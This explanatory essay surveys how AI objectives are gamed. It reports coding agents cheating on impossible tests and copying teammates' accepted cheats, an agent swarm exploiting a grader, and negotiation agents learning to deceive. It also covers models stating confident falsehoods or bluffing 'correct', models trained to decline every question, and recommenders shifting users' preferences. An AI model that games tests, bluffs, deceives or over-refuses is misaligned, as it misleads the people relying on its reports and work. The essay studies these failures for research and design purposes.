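A coding agent is a language model that can read and edit files and run programs. Developers commonly judge its work with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing these tests is a proxy for working correctly. A function that should calculate sales tax could pass three tests by returning three stored answers, but it would fail for every other price.

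Test gaming is older than language models. GenProg, a program that repairs software by trying out changes, once had to make another program's output match a file of correct answers. It deleted the file, and the test counted this as a success.

When an agent passes a fair test, it takes work to find out whether its code does the task or only games the test. The ImpossibleBench benchmark avoids this problem by making one test wrong. If a test expects 2 + 2 to equal 5, every correct program fails it, so a program that passes was almost certainly written just to pass the test.

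In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used problems from this benchmark in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. Vaid instructed agents not to alter or bypass the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if the task was impossible. To identify cheating, Vaid used a program that flagged suspicious submissions, followed by language models that read the code without being told which experimental condition it came from.

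Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then added a sentence to the instructions saying that the system would label code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. After that, 30 of 68 lone agents (44 per cent) cheated, though the rule against cheating was still in place and nobody had suggested breaking it.

In other experiments, agents worked in teams with a shared record of each member's code. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats on the record, with 78 agents in each condition.

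| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the ranking of models may depend on the setting. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

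Rejecting a cheat deterred other agents less than one might expect. When the record included a line reporting that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance, the share of agents that copied it fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 per cent of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Vaid offers two compatible explanations: an "accepted" label works as permission, and the code itself, even when rejected, shows an agent how to pass a test that no correct program can pass.

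Warnings worked well if they came early. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent still copied one that the system had accepted. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

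These rates are high partly because of the design. Every problem contained a test that an honest agent had to fail, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we can't conclude that 94 per cent of agents in ordinary teams would cheat. The habit also didn't always last. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

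No one trained or rewarded the agents during the experiments, so acceptance was only a label. The agents may have valued it because earlier training had rewarded them for passing tests, but these experiments can't confirm that.

Cheating also seems to have started without a planted example in a swarm of 100 research agents at Google DeepMind. According to the technology site tbreak, the agents had solved 37 problems legitimately when one of them found a way to exploit the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the agents cleared the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected, for instance by auditing the fake proofs or warning others, but they had no tools to stop the cheating.

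Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. This should stop the simplest kind of cheating, because stored answers don't work on inputs the agent has never seen.

### Tests that reject good work

An agent can also do the task and still get no credit if hidden tests require something that wasn't in the task description.

SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard measure of coding ability, consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug or a missing feature and has to change the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes the original project's tests, which the model can't see. Three software developers reviewed each problem before the benchmark's release.

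Even so, many of the tests were wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests required one particular way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description, sometimes because the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once and the description covered only one.

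The auditors looked only at problems that a model often failed, so 59.4 per cent is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But they found 82 flawed problems, so at least 16 per cent of the full 500 are flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, on a page that now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Overly strict tests can also reward memory of a project rather than coding ability. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model that had never seen the project could have written equally good code and failed.

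OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30 per cent of its 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so loose that incomplete work passes. The pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If 30 per cent of the tasks are broken and a model fails 20 per cent of all tasks, it must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

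Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured how much unstated requirements raise failure rates. In 25 of the 98 graded milestones of another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the task did not state and that an agent could not have inferred. Parts of a project with such a requirement failed in 80.6 per cent of runs, compared with 48.4 per cent for similar parts without one. Removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the agents, so a flawed benchmark may still be good enough for comparing systems even when its scores are an inaccurate measure of their ability.

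### Asking whether a maintainer would accept the code

Even a fair set of tests leaves out much of what people want from a programmer. METR (2026) asked the maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, who decide what goes into the code, to review changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents did not get comments and a second try, as a human programmer normally would, so METR does not treat the result as a fundamental limit on their ability. The models are also now more than a year old. Still, the result shows how far a test-based score could overstate the usefulness of an agent's first attempt.

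*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would merge a solution, meaning add it to the project. For the second version, which the coding company Cognition released in October 2026, more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They wrote criteria for what they would merge, and a solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero. Some criteria cover things a good colleague would do without being told, such as fixing the same bug in a second place not mentioned in the request.

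Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports that the best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 per cent. This is a weighted score on a list of criteria, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

The criteria are still a proxy, because the developers wrote them in advance and no maintainer decides about each new solution. Like the furniture designer's list of rules, they cover only what their writers thought of. The developers did work hard on them. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the original project had accepted, and checks by people and AI systems often found subtle faults in the originals. In one case an agent found a security hole that the project's maintainers had missed. A maintainer's approval is evidently an imperfect measure of good code too.

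### Admired and unwanted surprises

In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that astonished experts and proved pivotal. Krakovna and colleagues put this move, known as Move 37, at one end of a spectrum and the flipped block at the other. In both cases a search found a high-scoring solution that people had not expected. The rules of Go define winning completely, so a strange move that wins is a good move. The reward in the block task covered only part of what stacking means, so the agent could score well by flipping the block instead of stacking it.

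The search selects only by score, so it treats the two cases alike. A more thorough search will probably produce more surprises of both kinds. Keeping the system close to what people ordinarily do, as quantilisation does, might well have prevented the flipped block, but it would probably have prevented Move 37 too.

Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to place a solution on their spectrum, and different people can place the same behaviour differently. If a researcher only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a game's score, the circling boat is a success. The evolved radio is a bad clock for most purposes, but it might satisfy someone who only needed a steady signal on that desk.

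It often helps to check the result with a measurement that was not available during the search. Tests that the agent has never seen distinguish working code from stored answers. The radio stops oscillating when someone switches off the computer. But a check like this loses much of its value once developers start training systems to pass it, because it then becomes part of the objective.

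## Informative dialogue as an objective

Programmers can test an agent's code on inputs the agent has never seen, but few such checks exist for conversation. A traveller who asks a chatbot when the last train to Leeds leaves wants an informative reply. A designer who wants to reward such replies has to decide what to measure.

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice set out maxims describing what people expect of each other in conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for. They should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, keep to the point, and be clear and brief. For a traveller asking about a train, "23:10, from platform 4" meets all these expectations. "Trains leave from stations" is true but tells the traveller nothing new. The maxims can conflict, since a fuller answer is less brief, and Grice did not assign them weights.

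Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, doubted that anyone could write all this down as a formula. In the interview *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin, 2017), he said that the "intrinsic number of bits of complexity" in good dialogue is very high. Programming it all in would take a very long time, and the programmer would probably make a mistake. A simple formula would not contain enough information to match the goal. Four simple formulas for the traveller's question illustrate this.

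### Surprise

Information theory measures the information in a message by how surprising the message is. A message with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so a reply the traveller expects with probability 1/8 carries 3 bits. Twenty random letters carry 20 × log₂ 26, or about 94 bits, so a chatbot that maximised surprise would type gibberish.

Claude Shannon introduced his measure of information in 1948 to calculate how much a communication line can carry, and it works well for that purpose. He deliberately left meaning out. If a designer uses the measure to score a dialogue system's replies and allows only grammatical English, the highest-scoring reply is a sentence nobody would expect, such as an absurd answer about where a train leaves from.

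### What the listener believes afterwards

A better formula scores the chatbot's reply by the number of bits by which it reduces the listener's uncertainty. If the traveller thinks that eight departure times are equally likely, she starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. Gibberish now scores zero because it leaves her beliefs unchanged.

However, a false answer can reduce her uncertainty as much as a true one. If she trusts the chatbot and it says "23:10", she might put 93 per cent on that time and 1 per cent on each of the others. Her uncertainty falls by 2.4 bits whether or not a train leaves at 23:10. If the chatbot says "probably 23:10", she might put 65 per cent on it and 5 per cent on each of the others, which reduces her uncertainty by only 1.1 bits. "I don't know" scores zero. The highest-scoring policy is to name a time with complete confidence, which the chatbot can do without a timetable.

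The formula even penalises some helpful replies. If the traveller is wrongly certain that the last train leaves at 23:40, a warning that the timetable has changed makes her less certain, so it gets a negative score.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, define deception in a way that covers the confident guess. A system deceives someone if she responds to its message in a way that would be appropriate if some false claim were true, and her response benefits the system. They measure the benefit by the system's own objective, so the definition doesn't depend on whether a program can have intentions. A false departure time that earns 2.4 bits meets these conditions. If the reward had been for accuracy, the same false statement would count as an error rather than deception.

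The designer can repair the formula by scoring the change in the probability that the traveller gives to the correct time, again in bits.

| Reply | Reduction in uncertainty | Repaired score if 23:10 is right | Repaired score if 23:10 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "23:10" | 2.4 | 2.9 | −3.6 |
| "Probably 23:10" | 1.1 | 2.4 | −1.3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With these numbers, the plain answer has the highest expected score only if the chatbot has at least an 82 per cent chance of being right. Between 36 and 82 per cent, "probably" has the highest expected score, and below 36 per cent, "I don't know" does. This is close to what people want, but whoever calculates the score has to know the right answer, which is easy for train times and much harder for medical advice or history. The designer also has to choose the question, because the formula doesn't measure whether the traveller cares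 about departure times.

### Counting facts

Counting the facts in a reply is easier than measuring how informative it is, but the highest-scoring reply would then never end. It could say that the train leaves at 23:10, that it leaves after 23:09, that it does not leave at 23:11, and so on. The robot waiter that split one dish into several exploited its objective in the same way. A rule against trivial variations would still allow irrelevant facts, such as the history of Leeds station.

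Longer replies also contain more mistakes. If each claim independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a reply with five claims is entirely correct 59 per cent of the time, and a reply with thirty only 4 per cent of the time. Subtracting points for false claims would help, but the designer would again need to know which ones are false.

Modern training sometimes uses a more sophisticated version of this count. Developers write a rubric of criteria for a good answer to each question, and a language model checks which ones the answer meets. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 criteria for 500 questions. Criteria that reward including something had 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that reward leaving something out had 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent,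 while the share of omission criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. Answers also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. These are correlations, so the imbalance in the rubrics may not be the cause, but one would expect this result from a reward that mostly counts inclusions.

### Rewards written by hand

Before language models were good enough to grade conversations, researchers tried to write dialogue rewards by hand. Chatbots trained to predict likely replies often said "I don't know", which is a plausible response to almost anything. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016), Jiwei Li and colleagues had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and rewarded replies for being unlikely to provoke a response from a short list of dull ones, for differing from the same speaker's previous turn, and for fitting the conversation so far.

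The conversations lasted about 4.5 turns on average, compared with 2.7 for a chatbot trained only on prediction, and human judges usually preferred them. But the reward didn't measure truth, and a chatbot could score well by inventing a new topic whenever the old one ran out. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a hand-written reward could not cover everything that matters in a conversation, and said that feedback from people would be better. They also used conversation length as a measure of success, which comes close to rewarding a system for keeping users talking.

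A year later, Lewis and colleagues trained agents to negotiate with each other in words. According to Kenton and colleagues, the reward depended only on the outcome of the negotiation, with no penalty for language that people would not use. The agents developed a way of negotiating that worked against earlier versions of themselves but that humans could not understand. They also learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to.

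### Raters' scores and long answers

In the fourth formula, people rate each reply by their own sense of "informative". No rater would give twenty random letters a high score, so this formula doesn't reward gibberish. The ratings also cover relevance and clarity, which the other formulas don't measure.

Raters can only reward what they notice. A rater who doesn't know when the last train leaves can tell whether a reply is fluent and confident, but not whether it is true. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and systems trained on their ratings learn the same preference. An invented departure time may therefore get a better rating than an honest "I don't know", and flattery can raise ratings too.

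Longer answers also get higher ratings. They are often more complete, so raters have some reason to favour them, but a system optimised for high ratings can add length without adding anything useful. Singhal and colleagues found in *A Long Way to Go* (2023) that greater length accounted for most of the models' reward gains in training. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences.

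In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues measured the effect of verbosity on a popular leaderboard where a language model picks the better of two answers to each question. The same version of GPT-4 won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to be verbose. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate which answer would have won if both had been equally long, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6 per cent. The correction removes most of the advantage of verbosity on that leaderboard, though these are older models and the raters were not people.

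### Why models state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology trace false statements to two objectives, neither of which includes truth in the way people would want. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood, usually one that a model states with confidence.

The first objective is to predict text, so in its initial training a model learns to give each sentence roughly the probability it has in the training data. If a woman's birthday never appears there, the model still learns that "she was born on" usually comes before a date, so it supplies one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. Although the model can learn spelling patterns from other words, it can't infer her birthday from other people's.

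Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem by using the language model as a true-or-false classifier. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. It faces a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. They prove that

error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and *δ* measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual frequencies. For birthdays both corrections are small. If the classifier gets 10 per cent of the test wrong, then about 20 per cent or more of what the model generates is wrong. Generating true statements is therefore at least as hard as recognising them, and errors occur even if the training data contains none.

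A related result gives a minimum error rate to expect. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once is a good guide to the number that never appear.

These bounds apply to models fresh from initial training, and they do not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it had a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Knowing one's limits can also be easier than knowing the answer. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the paper, gives the example of a small model that knows no Māori and can say so when asked a question in Māori. Later stages of training could teach models to admit more often that they don't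 know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the second objective, a high score on standard tests, gives developers a reason not to teach them this.

### What a wrong answer costs

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right therefore scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. However uncertain the guess, abstaining never scores better.

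Suppose that a wrong answer loses a third of a point. The same guess now has an expected score of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × ⅓, or about −0.07, so silence is better. In general, if answering should score better than silence only when the chance of being right is above *t*, the penalty has to be *t*/(1 − *t*).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 20% guess | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|
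| 0 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1/3 | −0.07 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.60 | 50% |
| 3 | −2.20 | 75% |
| 9 | −7.00 | 90% |

Exams such as the American SAT and several Indian entrance tests have long penalised wrong answers more than blank ones. Yet of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, an admission of ignorance might get 3 or 4, and a fair reply containing made-up facts 5 or 6. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) found no credit for declining in the benchmarks it reviewed a year later.

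Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, show how this can rank models in the wrong order. They gave two OpenAI models SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first as usual and then with an instruction to make a best guess because errors carried no penalty. The last column applies a penalty of one third to their results.

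| Model and instructions | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions, penalty 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, usual | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 9.1 |
| o4-mini, usual | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −5.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −3.8 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −6.2 |

Under the usual instructions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy under the usual instructions came from declining to answer rather than from a lack of knowledge. Its extra guesses seem to have been right only about 9 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was right to decline most of those questions.

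### Stating the penalty in the question

A model can't tell when a guess is worthwhile unless it knows the penalty for errors, so adding a penalty to every test isn't enough to make models adapt. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose an "open rubric", in which each question includes the scoring for errors and declined answers.

They tried this on SimpleQA with four leading models of the time. They also tested a simple method for reducing errors, in which the model answers twice, checks whether its answers agree, and declines if they don't. The table shows average scores, where 1 is perfect.

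| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Penalty 1, unstated | Penalty 1, stated | Penalty 1, stated, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy score by 3 to 13 points, although it reduced errors. A developer who cares about an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When the question stated the penalty for errors, the check improved every score. It also improved accuracy slightly when the question said that errors carried no penalty, partly by design, because the model then used its second answer to pick the better of the two instead of declining.

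Stating the penalty also helped on its own, most of all for Grok 4. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but were still much too confident. The models are now several generations old, and the check takes three model calls instead of the one needed for a plain answer.

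The experiment changed only the instructions and the scoring, so it is evidence about how developers' incentives could change, not about what a model would learn if it were trained with such penalties.

### Training models to decline

Several studies from 2026 put the penalty or the credit for declining into the training reward. In the experiments in *KARL* (2026), when training rewarded only right answers, accuracy rose steadily while the share of declined questions quickly fell to zero, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

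Rewarding models for declining to answer can reduce errors. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a small Qwen model trained on multiple-choice medical questions received 0.3 points for "I don't know". Its share of wrong answers fell from 32.5 to 10.3 per cent, and it declined 41 per cent of the questions. It answered about 49 per cent correctly, and the paper reports that accuracy fell along with errors. The same reward made a smaller Granite model decline every question. On open-ended questions the method did not reduce errors, because the models initially said "I don't know" too rarely for the training to reinforce it.

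A model that refuses every question makes no false statements but is completely uninformative, so the penalty has replaced one misspecification with another. This failure can be hard to see during training, as Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. Suppose a model gets 40 per cent of its answers right, earning 1 for each correct answer and losing 1 for each wrong one. Answering everything earns −0.2 on average and refusing everything earns 0, so the average reward rises as the model refuses more questions. An ideal model would earn more than 0 by answering only the questions it is sure of, but a model that almost always refuses gets little information about which answers would have been rewarded. Che and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the usual penalty for moving away from the model's original behaviour weakens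 at the same rate and can't restore that behaviour.

They propose that the model should always answer and report its confidence, with separate rewards for the answer and the report. The report's reward has to be a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to an accurate probability. One such rule subtracts the square of the difference between the reported confidence and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 20 per cent chance of being right, reporting 20 per cent lowers the reward by 0.16 on average, and reporting 90 per cent lowers it by 0.65. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold, and users see "I don't know" instead of any answer that falls below it.

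*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trains the model itself to decide whether to answer. The user states a target, such as 90 per cent, and the model should answer only if its chance of being right is higher. Earlier researchers had tried to train a model this way and found that it ignored the target. Some concluded that one model couldn't learn so many attitudes to risk.

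He and colleagues found a simpler explanation in the arithmetic of a common training method. The method samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose two answers are right and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the rewards are 1, 1, −1 and −1, which these steps leave unchanged. With a penalty of 9, the average is −4 and the standard deviation is 5, so the results are again 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the larger penalty has no effect on what the model learns.

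They removed the division and scaled down the rewards for very high targets, where the penalties would otherwise have become enormous. When the target rose from 10 to 90 per cent, a model with 4 billion parameters declined about 49 per cent of questions, up from 19 per cent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered, averaged over eight benchmarks, rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The model responded to the target, but its accuracy was still well short of the 90 per cent the user had asked for.

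Most of this evidence comes from small models and questions with known answers. Ordinary conversation is very different, because many of the claims people make in it are hard to check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a simple version of this problem with programs that may contain a bug. The model can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which is rewarded without a check.

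Suppose a model earns 1 point for calling a program "correct", whether or not it is, and 1 point for a working counterexample. One model found a working counterexample in 73.5 per cent of its attempts, so on a buggy program an honest attempt would earn it 0.735 points on average, while a bluff (a false "correct") would earn 1. For honesty to earn this model more, the reward for a counterexample has to be above 1/0.735, or about 1.36. In seven combinations of models and tasks, no model ended up bluffing nearly all the time when the honest attempt was worth more. But too large a reward for reporting bugs also led to false answers. When the attempt was worth three times as much as the bluff, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

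On a logic task, models that had learned to bluff still represented the right answer internally. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple statistical test to the models' internal activity before training, and the test could still separate true statements from false ones afterwards. At least in that case, the reward had changed the models' answers without removing the information needed to answer honestly.

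### Choosing the penalty

Somebody also has to decide how heavily to penalise wrong answers. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) proposes a penalty of 4 for assistants that look up answers in a company's documents, so that answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 80 per cent. That seems reasonable for office questions, but Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. Overestimating the lift's capacity is also worse than underestimating it. Users rarely state how sure they want a chatbot to be, so a model in ordinary use has to infer the stakes.

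A test with a single penalty also treats a vague answer the same as no answer. Grice described a speaker who doesn't know which town a friend lives in and says "somewhere in the South of France". The speaker gives less information than the listener wanted because anything more specific would be a guess. Kalai and colleagues similarly contrast "September 30" with "sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. If the test accepts only an exact date, the vaguer answer earns nothing at best, even when it is the most informative true answer the model could have given.

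## Engagement as an objective in feeds and recommendations

Designers can find something to measure more easily in a social media feed than in a conversation, because the platform records when users click, watch, comment, share and come back the next day. Companies call this behaviour engagement, and large platforms rank posts mainly by how much of it they expect each one to produce. Engagement is different from what makes a feed worth reading to a user, who might want news of her friends and the occasional good article, without feeling worse afterwards.

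### How a ranking system builds a feed

The system first collects candidate posts, such as recent ones from accounts the user follows and popular ones from strangers. For each candidate, it predicts how likely this user is to take each of several actions. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first. Then it records what the user does and uses the new data to improve its predictions. The formula is

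score = Σ *w*ₐ × *P*(*a*)

where *P*(*a*) is the predicted probability of action *a* and *w*ₐ is its weight. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of action, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*.

Suppose that a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 10. The probabilities in this table are illustrative.

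| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10% | 1% | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Angry | 4% | 5% | 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54 |

The feed ranks the angry post first, even if the reader would choose the calm one on reflection. If the predictions are already accurate, more data would not change the order, but different weights could. The calm post would come first if a comment counted for less than 1.5 likes. The designer can't determine from click records how much a comment should count.

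### Three faults in one score

People's behaviour is often a poor sign of what they value. The reader may comment on the angry post because it annoyed her, and the formula counts that comment the same as one in a conversation she enjoyed. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob has spotted his friends in the photos. Their records are identical, so the system has no basis for treating them differently, although only Alice is likely to want an article about federal politics next.

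The score also leaves out harm to others. A man who enjoys reading that the other party's voters are wicked may want that feed, even on reflection. If it makes him ruder to his neighbours, the score doesn't include that harm, because it counts only his own actions on the platform. The objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content feed example omits community well-being, among other attributes, for the same reason.

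Finally, the system can raise its score by changing the user. The formula rewards a match between posts and people, and the system can improve that match by choosing different posts or by changing what the user responds to.

Asking readers what they value would help when the system misinterprets their behaviour. It would do little about harm to other people, and it would not help if the system had already changed what readers value.

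### Raising the score by changing the user

Russell's argument about feeds concerns systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement. As Kasirzadeh and Evans summarise it, such a system may learn to choose recommendations for their long-term influence on the user as well as their fit with her current interests. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, suggest two reasons why some users are easier to satisfy than others: there may be more content for some tastes, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones.

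An example with invented numbers shows why the time horizon matters. A viewer clicks on 30 per cent of the moderate political videos she sees and 10 per cent of the extreme ones. After she has seen ten extreme videos, her tastes change and she clicks on 60 per cent of the extreme videos that follow. If the system shows her 100 moderate videos, it gets 30 clicks on average. If it shows her 100 extreme ones, it gets 55 on average, 1 from the first ten and 54 from the rest. A system that maximises only the next click would never start showing her extreme videos, because 10 per cent is less than 30, but over 17 or more recommendations they get more clicks than moderate ones.

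The system can find this policy without any concept of persuasion, just by trying different sequences on many users and repeating the ones that get the most clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases where a recommender system changes its users' interests as a means of getting reward. In their causal diagram, a recommendation can affect the user's hidden interests, which affect her later clicks, which determine the reward. In their simulation, a standard learning algorithm consistently learned to polarise simulated users with its early recommendations, then show them political content that matched their new opinions.

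Carroll and colleagues try to measure such changes. They describe the user's preferences at time *t* by a list of numbers *u*ₜ, one for each feature of the content, and the item she chooses by a similar list *x*ₜ. Multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding up the results gives the value of the item to her, written *x*ₜ · *u*ₜ. They then compare this with *v*ₜ, the preferences she would have had under some course of events that the designer trusts:

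*D* = Σ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *v*ₜ]

Here E is the average over possible outcomes. Suppose the features are news and sport, and the user would like both equally if left alone, so her preferences would be *v* = (0.5, 0.5). After months of recommendations, her preferences are *u* = (0.9, 0.1), and the system now shows her only news, so *x* = (1, 0). The item is worth 0.9 to her now but would have been worth 0.5 without the recommendations, so it adds 0.4 to *D*. An ordinary engagement measure would record only the 0.9.

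In their simulations, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning drove users' preferences towards a single point. One optimised for only the next choice had a weaker incentive to do this, but still did it to a lesser degree. On a measure based on *D*, the reinforcement learning recommender did 35 per cent worse than the short-term one, which did 40 per cent worse than a recommender with a penalty for shifting preferences.

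Carroll and colleagues propose using what would happen if the user saw random recommendations as the trusted course of events. This resembles the way side-effect penalties compare an action with doing nothing, and it has a similar drawback. If a good recommendation led someone to discover jazz, the measure would count her new taste as suspicious. Carroll and colleagues accept that the measure will sometimes flag harmless systems.

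All of this work used simulated users whose tastes changed according to rules the researchers had chosen. It shows that the incentive exists and that ordinary algorithms can find policies that exploit it. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

YouTube's recommendations originally aimed for views, so a video got credit as soon as someone clicked on it. In a 2012 post, YouTube explained that this had rewarded videos that were good at attracting clicks, such as those with suggestive thumbnails. The company had begun to favour videos that increased the time people spent watching, including time spent on later videos. YouTube soon made a similar change to its search results.

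The 2012 post justifies the new proxy on the grounds that more watching signalled that viewers were happier with what they had found, and also created more opportunities for revenue. It doesn't discuss what should happen when more watching creates those opportunities but viewers aren't happier.

YouTube recalled in a later post that views immediately fell by 20 per cent, which makes sense if many earlier clicks had led to videos people didn't want. Some creators adapted to the new measure by making their videos shorter so that viewers would finish more of them, while others made theirs longer to accumulate more viewing time. YouTube told both groups that these tactics might backfire.

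Watch time is better evidence of interest than a click, but people also watch things they later regret. In the later post, an engineer admits that he has stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Metz writes in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that in late 2017 people were commenting on, liking and resharing Facebook posts less than before. In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank posts by "meaningful social interactions".

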